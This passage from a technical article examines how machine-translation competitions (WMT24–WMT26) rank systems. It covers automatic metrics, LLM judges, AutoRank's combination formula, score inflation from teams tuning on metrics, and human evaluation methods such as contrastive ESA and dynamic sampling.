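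The success of chrF and YiSi-1 depended on good references. Human judges ranked the reference first in some language pairs and in the middle of the field in others. In the second group, agreement was 0.14 to 0.16 lower for the five metrics that match words or characters, but only 0.03 lower for GPT-4.1. GEMBA-v2 led with 0.764 for the two language pairs that had no reference in the metrics task.

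Lavie and colleagues also measured how well each metric could flag disastrous translations, those with a human score below 10. They used F1, which combines the share of flagged translations that were bad with the share of bad translations that were flagged. For English into Egyptian Arabic, a second human annotator reached 98 per cent and the best metrics 84. The 84 is less impressive given that the source-only sentinel got 76. A program that flags everything would also get 76 if 61 per cent of the translations were disastrous. For Serbian, where flagging everything would score poorly, the second annotator reached 86 per cent, GPT-4.1 74 and chrF 17.

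At WMT26, LLM judges led on both passages and systems. According to the organisers' figures in *Hy-MT3*, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.736 on passages, measured by PDP, and 0.924 on systems, while chrF scored 0.601 and 0.890. The gap is four times as large on passages, so chrF is a much better choice for ranking systems than for picking the best of several candidates. The change of measure may have helped the judges on passages, but they were also newer models, and WMT had changed the languages and the human evaluation. Lavie and colleagues subtitled their 2026 findings "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the programme on Machine Translate, so a good judge doesn't have to be a large commercial model.

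Agreement figures do not tell a reader how large a lead has to be. For WMT25, Lavie and colleagues calculated two thresholds for each metric, both at 80 per cent confidence:

| Metric | Lead that is significant by the metric's own scores | Lead that predicts a significant human difference |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.0046 | 0.048 |
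| GPT-4.1 as judge | 1.5 | 6.1 |

A team can truthfully report a statistically significant gain of one BLEU point that annotators would probably not confirm. With CometKiwi, the smallest gain that annotators would probably confirm is ten times the smallest gain that is statistically significant.

### Climbing the metrics leaderboard

RankedCOMET, a WMT25 entry, shows that a small change to a metric can improve its ranking. Its developers left the COMET-22 model unchanged and replaced each score with its rank within the language pair. This keeps any two translations in the same order, so accuracy on passages stayed at 0.539. But it changes each system's average score, and soft pairwise accuracy rose from 0.709 to 0.716, which lifted the entry from the ninth group to the eighth. Ranks may average better than raw scores because a few extreme values distort them less.

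Developers normally tune their metrics for the contest's measures. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) chose among saved versions of their metric by accuracy with tie calibration and soft pairwise accuracy on WMT24 data. The version they entered averaged 0.876 at the system level across the nine WMT24 language pairs with ESA scores, but only 0.711 at WMT25. Much of the drop could come from harder texts and new languages. Still, a metric's score on the data used to select it poorly predicts its score in the next competition.

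Tencent's claim for its judge, TransRubric, needs similar caution. *Hy-MT3* reports that TransRubric reached an average agreement of 0.832 on the WMT26 data, compared with 0.830 for the best official entry, when both used Gemini 3.6 Flash. WMT had already published its results when Tencent made this comparison, so Tencent could have tried several prompts, which official entrants could not do. More importantly, Tencent scored its own translation models by running TransRubric on two other LLMs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5, which this test did not cover.

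Tencent did test those two on 651 translations between Chinese and English. They agreed with an expert standard on 59.9 per cent of pairs, compared with an average of 54.7 per cent for ten human annotators. The paper also stresses that TransRubric is more stable, since its scores for the same translation varied by 3.3 points and the annotators' by 15.6. But this compares ten runs of one program with ten different people. Stable scores also aren't necessarily accurate, since a program could give every translation 70.

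WMT (2026) limited teams to ten uploads and two final entries in that year's task on marking errors. The leaderboard compared their output with that of a simple baseline program, not with the human annotations, so teams could see whether a file had worked but learned nothing about the answers.

### Testing a metric under optimisation

All these measures test a metric on the translations in the competition. Optimisation favours translations that the metric overrates, which may be rare in that sample. In Jon and Bojar's experiment, the two versions of COMET agreed with people about equally well on normal output, but one was far more resistant to their search.

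WMT25 offers some evidence from real systems. Lavie and colleagues recalculated agreement using only systems that were unlikely to have been trained with metrics, mostly general-purpose LLMs and public translation services.

| Metric | All systems | Without systems likely tuned on metrics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
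| Sentinel, translation only | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.526 | 0.551 |

COMET's deficit to chrF shrank from 0.080 to 0.016, which supports the suspicion that years of tuning systems to COMET have made it a less reliable measure. But the sentinel improved most, and translation teams are unlikely to have tuned for it. Perhaps tuned systems produce the kind of text that all metrics trained on WMT ratings overrate, or perhaps the smaller set of systems was easier to rank. CometKiwi still performed poorly, so tuning is not its only problem.

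A direct test would use each metric to select translations. One system translates every passage 64 times, and the metric is used to pick the best of 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidates. Annotators then score the chosen translations without knowing how many candidates each was chosen from. If human scores keep rising with the number of candidates, the metric remains reliable under that much selection. If they level off or fall while the metric's score climbs, the organiser knows how much selection makes it unreliable.

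Organisers can run a rough version of this test without any new annotation. WMT25 has human scores for around 20 systems' translations of the same passages, so a program can draw a few translations of a passage at random, select the one the metric scores highest and look up its human score. Wu and colleagues ran a similar test with eight translations. The rough version makes the metric look better than it is, because translations from 20 systems differ more in quality than 64 attempts by one system.

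A metric used as a reward needs a harder test, because reinforcement learning can exploit flaws that reranking never exposes. Organisers would have to train a copy of the same model for each metric and have people judge the results, as in WMT's 2011 pilot.

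## Combining several metrics into one ranking

No metric in these tests is reliable enough to rank systems alone, so organisers often combine several. A combined ranking is also harder to game, because a team would have to exploit different flaws in several metrics.

If five metrics make independent random errors of the same typical size, averaging them reduces the typical error to about 0.45 times that size, but it doesn't reduce an error that favours the same system on every metric. A test set of several hundred passages already evens out most random errors, so the main reason to combine metrics is to offset the systematic ones.

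Metrics disagree often enough for the method of combining them to matter. For each paragraph in the WMT25 test set, Kocmi and colleagues sorted the systems into ten equal groups by each metric's score. In 24 per cent of about 370,000 cases, at least two metrics placed the same translation six or more groups apart. In the most common large split, Command A, used as a judge, placed the translation lowest and xCOMET placed it highest.

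### BLEU and edit distance in GALE

An early combination comes from GALE, a translation and language-processing programme that the US defence research agency DARPA started in 2005. Its official measure relied on people, who corrected each translation with as few edits as possible until it had the meaning of the reference. Teams could not run that measure thousands of times while tuning, so some of them tuned on a pair of automatic metrics instead:

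$$\frac{\mathrm{TER}-\mathrm{BLEU}}{2}$$

TER (translation edit rate) is the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference, divided by the length of the reference. Lower is better for both TER and the combination. TER counts a missing word and a wrong word as one edit each, so tuning on it alone can make translations too short. BLEU's brevity penalty counteracts this by lowering the score of output that is shorter than the reference.

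The pair does less well on meaning. The reference below is again "The committee approved the new budget on Monday", and BLEU is on a scale of 0 to 1.

| Output | TER | BLEU | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee rejected the new budget on Monday | 0.125 | 0.595 | −0.235 |
| The committee approved the new | 0.375 | 0.549 | −0.087 |
| On Monday the committee passed the new budget | 0.250 | 0 | 0.125 |

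The translation that reverses the meaning scores best and the good paraphrase scores worst, because both metrics count matching words. Combining metrics protects only against flaws that they do not all share, such as a preference for short output.

### How AutoRank works

AutoRank, which WMT used in 2024 and 2025, is the best-documented combination in a translation competition. For most language pairs, the 2025 version combined five metrics:

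- GPT-4.1 and Command A, two LLM judges that used the GEMBA prompt without a reference.
- MetricX-24 and xCOMET, two learned metrics that used a reference.
- CometKiwi, a learned metric that used only the source text.

The organisers wanted each kind of metric to compensate for the weaknesses of the others. A metric that uses a reference can be unreliable when the reference is poor, and CometKiwi can overrate fluent text in the wrong language, so the judges' prompt named the target language. For language pairs without a reference, the organisers dropped CometKiwi because MetricX and xCOMET can also score a translation against the source text alone.

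The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* gives the procedure. Let $x_s^{(m)}$ be the average score of system $s$ on metric $m$, with MetricX made negative so that higher is always better. The program subtracts the median of all the systems' scores on that metric and divides by a measure of their spread:

$$z_s^{(m)}=\frac{x_s^{(m)}-\mathrm{median}^{(m)}}{D^{(m)}},\qquad D^{(m)}=\max\left(\varepsilon,\;Q_{100}^{(m)}-Q_{25}^{(m)}\right)$$

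$Q_{100}$ is the best score and $Q_{25}$ is the 25th percentile, the score that a quarter of the systems fall below. The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The program then averages a system's $z$ values with equal weights to get $\bar z_s$, and stretches the averages onto a scale from 1 for the best system to $N$ for the worst, where $N$ is the number of systems:

$$\mathrm{AutoRank}_s = 1+(N-1)\,\frac{\bar z_{\max}-\bar z_s}{\bar z_{\max}-\bar z_{\min}}$$

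The result is usually not a whole number, and the gaps between systems reflect the gaps between their averages.

The exceptions were Bhojpuri and Maasai, which the organisers ranked by chrF++ alone. The other metrics' scores barely correlated with one another for these languages. Across individual paragraphs, the correlation between xCOMET and GPT-4.1 was about −0.01 for Bhojpuri and −0.09 for Maasai, compared with 0.54 for Czech. Marathi had the same problem (0.03), but it had no reference translation, which chrF++ requires.

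The ranking of machine systems by chrF++ alone agreed well with the human ranking for Bhojpuri (Spearman's correlation of 0.83) but poorly for Maasai (about 0.3), where the human scores were all very low.

### Three invented systems

Suppose both LLM judges score system A highest, B's team tuned it on learned metrics, and C is weak. Each cell gives the raw score, then the $z$ value.

| Metric | A | B | C | $D$ |
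|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 90 (0.33) | 86 (0) | 70 (−1.33) | 12 |
| Command A as judge | 84 (0.25) | 82 (0) | 70 (−1.50) | 8 |
| MetricX, made negative | −6 (0) | −5 (0.50) | −8 (−1.00) | 2 |
| xCOMET | 0.58 (0) | 0.64 (0.75) | 0.54 (−0.50) | 0.08 |
| CometKiwi | 0.63 (0) | 0.66 (0.75) | 0.61 (−0.50) | 0.04 |
| Average $z$ | 0.12 | 0.40 | −0.97 | |
| AutoRank | 1.41 | 1 | 3 | |

For GPT-4.1, the median is 86. With three systems, the 25th percentile is halfway between the two lowest scores, at 78, so $D$ is 90 − 78 = 12. A's value is therefore (90 − 86)/12 = 0.33. A's AutoRank is 1 + 2 × (0.40 − 0.12)/(0.40 + 0.97) = 1.41.

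B wins although both judges prefer A, because three of the five metrics are learned metrics. For A to win, the two judges would need about 70 per cent of the total weight instead of 40.

The scaling limits how much a team can gain from one metric. Since $D$ includes the best score, the leader's $z$ value cannot exceed 1. If B's xCOMET score rose from 0.64 to an implausible 0.90, its $z$ value would rise only from 0.75 to 0.94 and its average by 0.04. A team therefore gains more from a moderate lead on several metrics than from a huge lead on one.

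### What changed after WMT24

The first version of the WMT24 ranking used only MetricX-23 and CometKiwi. In *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) explain that they left out BLEU and chrF because both agree poorly with human judgments, especially when comparing different types of systems. They also warned that any system built with COMET or MetricX would get inflated scores.

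In 2024 the program rescaled each metric's scores separately to run from 1 to $N$ and then averaged the two. One very bad system could therefore push all the others into a narrow range. For Czech into Ukrainian, a system called CycleL had a MetricX error of 19.5 and an AutoRank of 21, while the first 17 systems all fell between 1.0 and 3.0.

Squeezing a metric's scores can also change the ranking, because it reduces that metric's influence on the average. Suppose an LLM judge gives five systems 90, 80, 75, 70 and 0, and a learned metric gives them 0.60, 0.63, 0.58, 0.56 and 0.53. The first system scores highest with the judge, and the second scores highest on the learned metric.

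| Scaling | First system's lead with the judge | Second system's lead on the learned metric | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, by the full range | 10/90 = 0.11 | 0.03/0.10 = 0.30 | Second |
| 2025, from the 25th percentile up | 10/20 = 0.50 | 0.03/0.07 = 0.43 | First |

Under the 2024 method, the fifth system's score of zero leaves the judge's scores for the other four with almost no effect on how those four rank. The 2025 method prevents this as long as fewer than a quarter of the systems score that low.

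The published scores are still squeezed together, because the last step sets one end of the scale by the worst system. For English into Serbian in Latin script, the system NLLB received almost no points from either judge and had an AutoRank of 35, while the best nine systems fell between 1.0 and 3.0. A gap of one AutoRank point therefore means different things in different language pairs. Both versions also depend on which systems enter, since a new system can shift the spread of each metric and so change the order of two others.

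### How much protection averaging gives

Suppose tuning raises a system's scaled score on one metric by $g$ without improving the translations. If there are $k$ metrics and each of the others rises by a share $r$ of that amount, the average rises by

$$\frac{g+(k-1)rg}{k}=g\,\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

With five metrics and no spillover ($r=0$), the average rises by $0.2g$. With $r=0.6$, it rises by $0.68g$, so averaging removes less than a third of the inflation.

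| Number of metrics | $r=0$ | $r=0.3$ | $r=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.62 |

However many metrics an organiser adds, the surviving share never falls below $r$. Replacing one of five similar metrics with a very different one therefore helps more than adding five more like them.

The *Preliminary Ranking* warns that learned metrics often correlate highly with one another and that teams may have optimised for LLM judges too. For English into Czech, it reports correlations of 0.71 to 0.75 among the three learned metrics and 0.76 between the two judges, but only about 0.53 between xCOMET and either judge. These correlations are not values of $r$, because metrics also agree when they are both right, but they suggest that AutoRank had closer to two independent measures than five.

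$r$ can be roughly estimated from the scores of Shy-hunyuan-MT, the Tencent system that AutoRank overrated in 2025. Because the metrics use different scales, the table divides the system's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro by Gemini's lead over Command A, for English into Czech. The last column subtracts the same ratio computed from human scores.

| Scored by | Lead over Gemini | Excess over the human figure |
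|---|---|---|
| xCOMET | 1.30 | 1.43 |
| CometKiwi | 1.04 | 1.17 |
| MetricX | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Command A as judge | −0.02 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | −0.23 | −0.10 |
| Human judges | −0.13 | 0 |

Tencent had used xCOMET as a reward, so $g$ is its excess on that metric, 1.43. The excess on the other four metrics averages 32% of $g$, and the excess on all five averages 0.65. Combining the metrics removed a little over half of the inflation, but the rest was enough to put the system in first place. The estimate depends on a single human annotator and on using Command A as the point of comparison, so only the general pattern is reliable. Scores on the other learned metrics were also inflated, but scores from the LLM judges barely were, even though Tencent's reward also included an LLM judge.

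### Mean, average rank or worst score

An organiser can instead use rank fusion, which ranks the systems on each metric and averages the ranks. This removes the problem of different scales, but it also ignores the size of each lead, so a small gain can move a system up several places when scores are close. For English into Czech, nine systems had MetricX errors between 6.0 and 6.9 on the 25-point scale. An improvement from 6.9 to 6.4 would move a system past four others.

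Ranking each system by its worst metric result makes gaming harder, since a team gains nothing by raising a score that is already good. But one poor metric can then give a good translation a low rank. For English into Icelandic, Command A rated the human translation 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did, yet human evaluators placed that translation first. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that Command A underrates it, because Cohere did not optimise the model for Icelandic.

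These methods can be tried on the published English-into-Czech scores for the 19 machine systems that people also scored. The correlation is again Spearman's.

| Method | Correlation with the human order | First place |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRank, five metrics | 0.82 | Shy-hunyuan-MT |
| Average rank, five metrics | 0.79 | Shy-hunyuan-MT |
| Worst rank, five metrics | 0.82 | Shy-hunyuan-MT |
| Average score, two LLM judges only | 0.94 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
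| Average rank, MetricX and CometKiwi only | 0.49 | Shy-hunyuan-MT |

The choice of metrics mattered far more than the method of combining them. No rule for combining all five metrics could recover the right winner, because Shy-hunyuan-MT led on three and came third on the other two. The best subset is easy to find once the human scores are known, but an organiser has to choose beforehand. One language pair is also little evidence that two judges would do as well elsewhere.

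### Fixed or learned weights

Equal weights look crude when some metrics are clearly better than others. The alternative is to learn the weights from past human scores, as Zhang, Vasselli and colleagues (2026) did in *Dynamic Meta-Metrics*. They trained several combinations of overlap counts, learned metrics and an LLM judge on WMT data from 2021 to 2024, then tested them on WMT25 translations from English into Czech, Chinese, Japanese and Ukrainian.

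| Metric or combination | Passages (accuracy with tie calibration) | Systems (soft pairwise accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, alone | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| COMET-22, alone | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| GEMBA on a smaller model, alone | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Small neural network | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Weights found by trial-and-error search | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Weights fitted by least squares | 0.48 | 0.37 |

The neural network was slightly better than Gemini on passages but clearly worse on systems, which are what competitions rank. The least-squares weights put systems in the wrong order more often than the right one, possibly because the metrics were so similar. Similar metrics can lead least squares to give some of them large weights of opposite sign that happen to fit the old data. The main results include no plain average, so they do not show whether any of these combinations would have beaten equal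 weights.

Zhang and colleagues also let the weights vary with the type of source text. This did not improve the neural network, but it showed that BLEU mattered most for very short texts and COMET for long literary ones. If an organiser published these weights, teams would know which metric to target for each type of text.

Another danger is what the researchers call metric-on-metric overfitting. If one metric overrates literal translations of speech, for example, and this happens to match the old human scores, the program can learn to rely on the flaw. Learned weights also reflect how reliable a metric was before teams started tuning for it. Teams gain most by optimising for the metric with the largest weight, and the weights stay the same until new human scores arrive. For a competition, equal weights across a few very different metrics are safer.

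### Undisclosed and excluded metrics

Teams can prepare for a combination of metrics if they know about it in advance. Before the 2025 competition, WMT (2025) announced that a panel of LLM judges would produce the automatic ranking "to minimize the metric bias", and recommended COMET for developing systems. The announcement did not name the judges, but GEMBA prompts were public and some teams used one of them as a reward.

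An organiser could keep the metrics secret until submissions close, then publish them with the results so that others can check the ranking. How much this helps depends on the metrics. Keeping MetricX and CometKiwi secret would have achieved little against Tencent's system, because both overrated it even though its published reward contained neither. A secret LLM judge from another developer looks more promising, since GPT-4.1 and Command A hardly overrated the system even though it was trained partly with another LLM judge. This evidence comes from only one case, however, and a metric stays secret for only one round. Someone with no ties to a competing team should choose the secret metrics, because an organiser whose employer has an entry would know what to tune for.

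Another proposal is to exclude every metric that entrants declare they used, but this could have made the 2025 ranking worse. Tencent declared BLEU, xCOMET and an LLM judge with a GEMBA prompt. If the organisers had removed xCOMET and both GEMBA judges, only MetricX and CometKiwi would have remained. On those two metrics, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranks first for English into Czech, Laniqo's weak system sixth and Gemini seventh. Excluding xCOMET alone would have left CometKiwi, which has most of the same inflation.

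The 2024 data support the same conclusion. Agreement with human scores fell slightly when Pombal and colleagues dropped COMET, because one team had used it, and averaged four other metrics instead.

Excluding declared metrics also creates bad incentives. A team could hide the metrics it used, or declare one on which its system does badly to have it removed. If many teams declare different metrics, none may be left. Excluding a metric only for the team that used it avoids this, but the organiser then compares systems on different scales. It makes more sense to collect the declarations, keep the metrics and treat a lead that depends on declared or closely related metrics as unproven.

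### When a combination is enough

A combined ranking is good enough for coarse decisions, such as removing broken output or choosing which half of the systems people should evaluate. Moderate score inflation rarely changes those decisions except near the cutoff, where the organiser can let a few extra systems through. A combined ranking can also separate systems that are far apart on every kind of metric, if no team has optimised for those metrics or closely related ones.

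A simple check is to recalculate the ranking without each family of metrics in turn. With the three invented systems, B stays first without the judges, but A comes first without the learned metrics. C comes last either way. The order of A and B therefore depends on which family is right, which cannot be determined from the average. The check can miss an error that all the metrics share, as with GALE's pair, so a stable order is necessary but not sufficient for trusting the ranking.

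Combining metrics mostly delays gaming for the top places in a competition that repeats every year. Once teams know the formula, they can use the average as a training reward or to choose their output. All the metrics can then rise together, and averaging does not remove the inflation. The translations may also improve, as they did when researchers decoded with several metrics, but the organiser can no longer tell from the score how much. For 2026, WMT (2026) largely stopped using metrics to choose systems for human evaluation.

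## Human evaluation as the deciding measure

After human judges overturned the automatic ranking at WMT25, WMT gave them the deciding role almost everywhere in 2026. Human scores also contain errors, and the size of those errors depends on what annotators see, how they record their judgements and how organisers average the results.

### From a translation to a score

The simplest procedure is direct assessment (DA), in which an annotator reads the source and one translation, then scores the translation from 0 to 100. It is quick, but nobody can tell afterwards why a translation received a particular score.

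Under MQM, the annotator only marks and labels errors, and a formula works out the score. With the weights that Freitag and colleagues used in 2021 to test MBR decoding, a passage with $M$ major errors and $m$ minor ones gets

$$5M+m$$

where lower is better. One major error (5) is therefore slightly worse than four minor ones (4). If a major error counted 3, the order would flip, so the choice of weights can decide a close ranking.

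ESA drops MQM's error categories and has the annotator assign the overall score. WMT used ESA for its human evaluation in 2024 and for most of it in 2025.

Contrastive ESA (cESA) shows several translations of the same document side by side. The annotator marks the errors in each translation and scores it in steps of five, with a description for each score band. For example, a score of 65 to 80 means the text needs light proofreading, and 45 to 60 means it is usable only after substantial revision. Annotators can change earlier scores, which helps when they notice a type of error late.

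Some variants change the labels or the starting point. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes RATE, which has five severity levels and scores accuracy and fluency separately, so it can reveal a system that improved one at the expense of the other. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes an annotation tool that also supports a version of ESA in which a QE metric marks likely errors in advance and the annotator corrects the marks. This is risky in a competition because the output of a system tuned on that metric would start with fewer marks, and the annotator would have to find the errors the metric missed.

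### Time and agreement

Zouhar and colleagues tested contrastive ESA in two trials, using professional translators and WMT25 texts translated from English into Japanese. The first trial compared it with ordinary ESA, which shows one translation at a time. The second varied the number of translations on the screen. They measured disagreement as the average gap in points between two scores for the same translation, and stability as the average Kendall's tau between the ranking from part of the data and the ranking from all of it.

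| Trial | Protocol | Seconds per segment | Disagreement between annotators | Disagreement with own earlier score | Errors marked per segment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ESA | 151.0 | 15.9 | 5.9 | 2.8 | 0.964 |
| 1 | cESA, one translation | 167.3 | 13.4 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 0.962 |
| 2 | cESA, one translation | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 | 0.802 |
| 2 | cESA, two | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 | 0.786 |
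| 2 | cESA, three | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 0.813 |
| 2 | cESA, four | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 0.797 |

The two trials had different annotators and systems, so only rows from the same trial are comparable. Showing three translations instead of one cut the time by 31 per cent. For 20 systems and 330 passages, that would reduce the work for one language pair from about 143 hours to 98. Annotators also agreed with one another slightly more, but they marked fewer errors, so some of the time saved may come from less thorough reading.

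Scores rose by between 1.6 and 6.5 points when three translations were on the screen, and the human translation moved from fifth place to third. Scores collected with different numbers of translations per screen are therefore not comparable. The position of a translation on the screen made little difference. Translations scored lower by a very small but consistent amount when shown beside a stronger one, and random grouping spreads this effect across the systems.

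These trials also show how closely a second human evaluation reproduces the first ranking. For the nine machine systems that had official WMT25 scores for the same language pair, the official order and the order from the three-translation trial have a Spearman's correlation of 0.85. Mistral Medium fell from third to sixth of the nine, and Claude 4 rose from sixth to third. AutoRank matched the official human order more closely, at 0.93, but the nine systems do not include Shy-hunyuan-MT or In2x, which AutoRank had badly overrated. The three-translation trial used only 97 passages and no fiction, so the differences from the official order may reflect the texts as well as the annotators.

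### How close scores become clusters

Before publishing rankings, organisers test whether each pair of systems differs significantly. WMT used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test in 2025, according to the survey of past practice in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026). The test ranks the differences between two systems' scores on each passage by size, then checks whether the differences favouring one system outweigh those favouring the other by more than chance would explain.

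In a competition with $N$ systems, one that loses significantly to $l$ others and beats $w$ others gets a range of places from $l+1$ to $N-w$. Here is an invented example with five systems:

| System | Average score | Significantly better than | Significantly worse than | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86 | D, E | none | 1–3 |
| B | 85 | E | none | 1–4 |
| C | 83 | E | none | 1–4 |
| D | 82 | E | A | 2–4 |
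| E | 74 | none | A, B, C, D | 5 |

A line separates two clusters only where every system above it beats every system below it. A, B, C and D therefore share a cluster, even though A is significantly better than D. Systems in the same cluster are not necessarily equal, and the ranges give more detail than the clusters.

How large a lead has to be depends mainly on noise and the number of passages. When ten annotators scored the same translations for *Hy-MT3*, the variance of their scores averaged 286. If different people score two systems on 330 passages, this noise alone gives the difference in averages a standard error of

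$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 286}{330}}\approx 1.3 \text{ points}$$

A lead then needs to be about 2.6 points to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Halving that threshold takes four times as many passages. The threshold is lower when the same person scores both systems, because that person's strictness cancels out.

Human evaluation often cannot distinguish the leading systems. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reanalysed eight WMT24 systems and found that ESA scores put seven of them in one cluster. Even the full WMT24 data added only one more cluster, which separated the human translation from the rest. A large top cluster can mean that the systems are equally good or that the organisers had too little annotation to separate them.

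The tests can also show differences that do not exist. Twenty systems make 190 pairs, so if all were equally good, testing each pair at the 5 per cent level would still produce nine or ten significant differences on average. Organisers can reduce this number with a stricter threshold, but that makes the clusters larger.

### The systems that nobody reads

Until 2025, human judges saw only the systems selected by AutoRank and a few entry rules. This kind of selection can exclude systems that judges would rank highly, as the English-into-Japanese results show. If the organisers had been able to afford human evaluation for only eight of the 18 machine systems and had chosen the eight with the best AutoRank, they would have dropped Mistral Medium and DeepSeek-V3, which the judges placed third and eighth. They would have kept In2x and KIKIS, which came 12th and 14th.

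The missing human scores for dropped systems also affect research on metrics. If people score only the systems that metrics rated highly, the data contain few good systems that metrics underrate, and agreement between metrics and human scores may look stronger than it is.

### What WMT did in 2026

WMT opened human evaluation to every primary submission except broken outliers. If the number of entries was extremely high, the organisers could also drop the worst unconstrained systems, but no constrained ones. Without a preliminary automatic ranking, systems could no longer get the kind of early publicity that Tencent had enjoyed in 2025. To make the larger evaluation affordable, the organisers combined contrastive annotation with dynamic sampling, which gives weaker systems progressively less of the annotators' time. Machine Translate lists their findings under the title *Contrastive Dynamic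 Human Evaluation at Scale*.

Kanojia and colleagues, who analysed the published scores, report that 383 annotators marked 561,481 error spans in the output of 48 systems, including human translations. No annotator contributed more than 3.8 per cent of the annotations. WMT25 had used 158 annotators over two months.

Kanojia and colleagues compared their own entry with the six strongest participating systems, using 16 of the 23 language pairs. Combining their two groups of passages gives these approximate averages:

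| System | Approach | Average human score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General-purpose model | 82.7 |
| TRIVE | Agent that merges and verifies translations | 82.6 |
| Wayfinder | Several models with a final check | 82.6 |
| Lumen | Model trained to follow translation instructions | 82.4 |
| UvA-MT | Two LLMs, with an LLM judge choosing the output | 80.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | General-purpose model | 80.2 |

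These figures are not the official ranking, and the averages of the first four systems are too close to determine a winner. A human translation written from scratch came first among all 44 entries in these language pairs. But it covered only six of the pairs, and because of dynamic sampling, people scored different passages for different systems.

Three of the six systems combine or select among several translations. At WMT25, reranking had sometimes improved entries' metric scores more than their human ratings. Here people gave the high scores, so any advantage from these methods was also apparent to readers.

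### How dynamic sampling works

If annotators score every system on every passage, much of their work goes into separating the 17th system from the 18th. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, propose deciding as the scores come in which system to evaluate next. Their simplest good method has five steps:

1. Annotators score every system on the same five passages.
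2. The program averages the scores and ranks the systems.
3. It picks a system at random, with a probability proportional to 1 divided by its current rank.
4. An annotator scores that system on the next passage in its queue.
5. The program updates the ranking and returns to step 3 until the budget runs out.

Suppose 20 systems share a budget of 1,000 scores, and each system's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The leader gets about 28 per cent of the scores and the last system gets 1.4 per cent, whereas equal allocation would give each system 5 per cent.

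| Allocation | Scores for 1st and 2nd | Standard error of their difference | Scores for 19th and 20th | Standard error of their difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50 and 50 | 4.0 | 50 and 50 | 4.0 |
| By rank | 278 and 139 | 2.1 | 15 and 14 | 7.5 |

The method roughly halves the error at the top of the ranking and almost doubles it at the bottom. It also devotes much of the evaluation effort to the leading system, even when that system is far ahead and needs no further checking.

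A second method avoids this by looking for close contests. For systems $a$ and $b$, with average scores $\hat\mu$, standard deviations $\sigma$ and $n$ scores each, it estimates the probability that their current order is right:

$$\Phi\left(\frac{|\hat\mu_a-\hat\mu_b|}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2/n_a+\sigma_b^2/n_b}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each system has 100 scores with a standard deviation of 20, a lead of 2 points gives a probability of 0.76, and a lead of 10 points gives more than 0.999. Another score would add almost nothing to the second probability, so the program collects it where it would raise the probability most, giving extra weight to systems near the top.

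The researchers simulated these methods on 37 human evaluations from WMT's 2023 to 2025 competitions, with about 290,000 scores in all. They measured success with a weighted Kendall's tau, in which each system's weight is 1 divided by the square of its rank. The order of the first and second systems therefore counts about 2,000 times as much as the order of the ninth and tenth. These are averages over budgets of different sizes:

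| Allocation | Weighted tau |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.924 |
| Mostly to the current leader, otherwise at random | 0.947 |
| To the least certain contests | 0.950 |
| By rank | 0.951 |
| By a program that knows the final ranking | 0.951 |

The gain is thus a more accurate ranking of the top systems for the same money, on a measure designed to favour those systems. The rank method did as well as a program that looked up the answer one step ahead. Zouhar and colleagues also prove that allocating by rank is optimal for this measure if every system's scores vary equally, which is only approximately true of real scores.

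WMT26 adopted dynamic sampling, which WMT described as a mechanism that "gradually samples weaker systems less and less". The public description doesn't name the variant, but the Pearmut tool, which WMT planned to use, implements the one that mostly picks the current leader.

### When systems have different passages

Dynamic sampling can make plain averages misleading, because some systems end up with scores for more passages than others. Suppose system X gets 80 on an easy passage and 60 on a hard one, while Y has only a score of 85 on the easy passage. The plain averages are 70 and 85, which puts Y 15 points ahead. But X scored 20 points lower on the hard passage, so Y would probably have scored about 65 on it, giving Y an average of 75 and a lead of about 5 points.

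The researchers' correction does the same for all systems at once by modeling each score as the system's quality plus the passage's difficulty. It matters most when the passages arrive in order of difficulty. When easy passages came first, the rank method's result fell to 0.849 with plain averages, worse than equal allocation, and rose to 0.903 with the correction. When passages came in random order, plain averages worked as well as the correction.

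A system can also rank too low at the start by chance. In the example above, five passages give a standard error of about 9 points, so the first ranking of similar systems is mostly noise. The rank method can recover because every system keeps some chance of being chosen next, and the ranking becomes right if annotation continues long enough. Annotators may also grow stricter as they see more good translations, which would lower the leaders' scores. Contrastive annotation could strengthen this effect, since leading systems will appear side by side more often.

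### Using metrics to save annotation

Metrics can still reduce the cost of human evaluation without deciding who wins. In the prediction-powered evaluation that Gao, Sicilia and Shi propose, people score a random sample of the passages and a metric scores all of them. The estimate of system A's lead over system B is

$$\hat\delta=\lambda \bar f_U+\left(\bar y_L-\lambda \bar f_L\right)$$

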